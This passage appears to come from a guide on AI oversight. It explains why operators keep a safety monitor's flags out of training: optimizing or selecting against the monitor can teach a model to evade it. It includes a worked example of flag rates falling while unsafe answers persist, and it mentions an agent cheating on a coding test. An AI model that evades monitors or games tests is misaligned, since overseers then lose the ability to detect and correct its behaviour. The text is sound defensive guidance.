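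An operator that wants to keep relying on a monitor should therefore exclude the monitor's output from the model's rewards. The output can also enter training indirectly. Product logs used for training may contain refusals and scores, and a team that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest flags may be choosing the one best at avoiding detection.

An operator who leaves the monitor out of training gives up its flags as an easy source of examples of what the model does wrong. The operator can still use the flags to find problems and have people work out the cause. If an agent cheats on a coding test, for example, fixing the test removes the reward for cheating without teaching the agent what the monitor detects.

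If the operator does train on a monitor's output, it needs another way to measure the result. Suppose the monitor's flag rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent during training, but people labeling a random sample still find that 2 per cent of answers are unsafe. The model has learned to evade the monitor, and the monitor's scores no longer mean what they did. A second monitor kept out of training can give a warning with less human labeling, but monitors often make the same mistakes, so the model may have learned to evade both.
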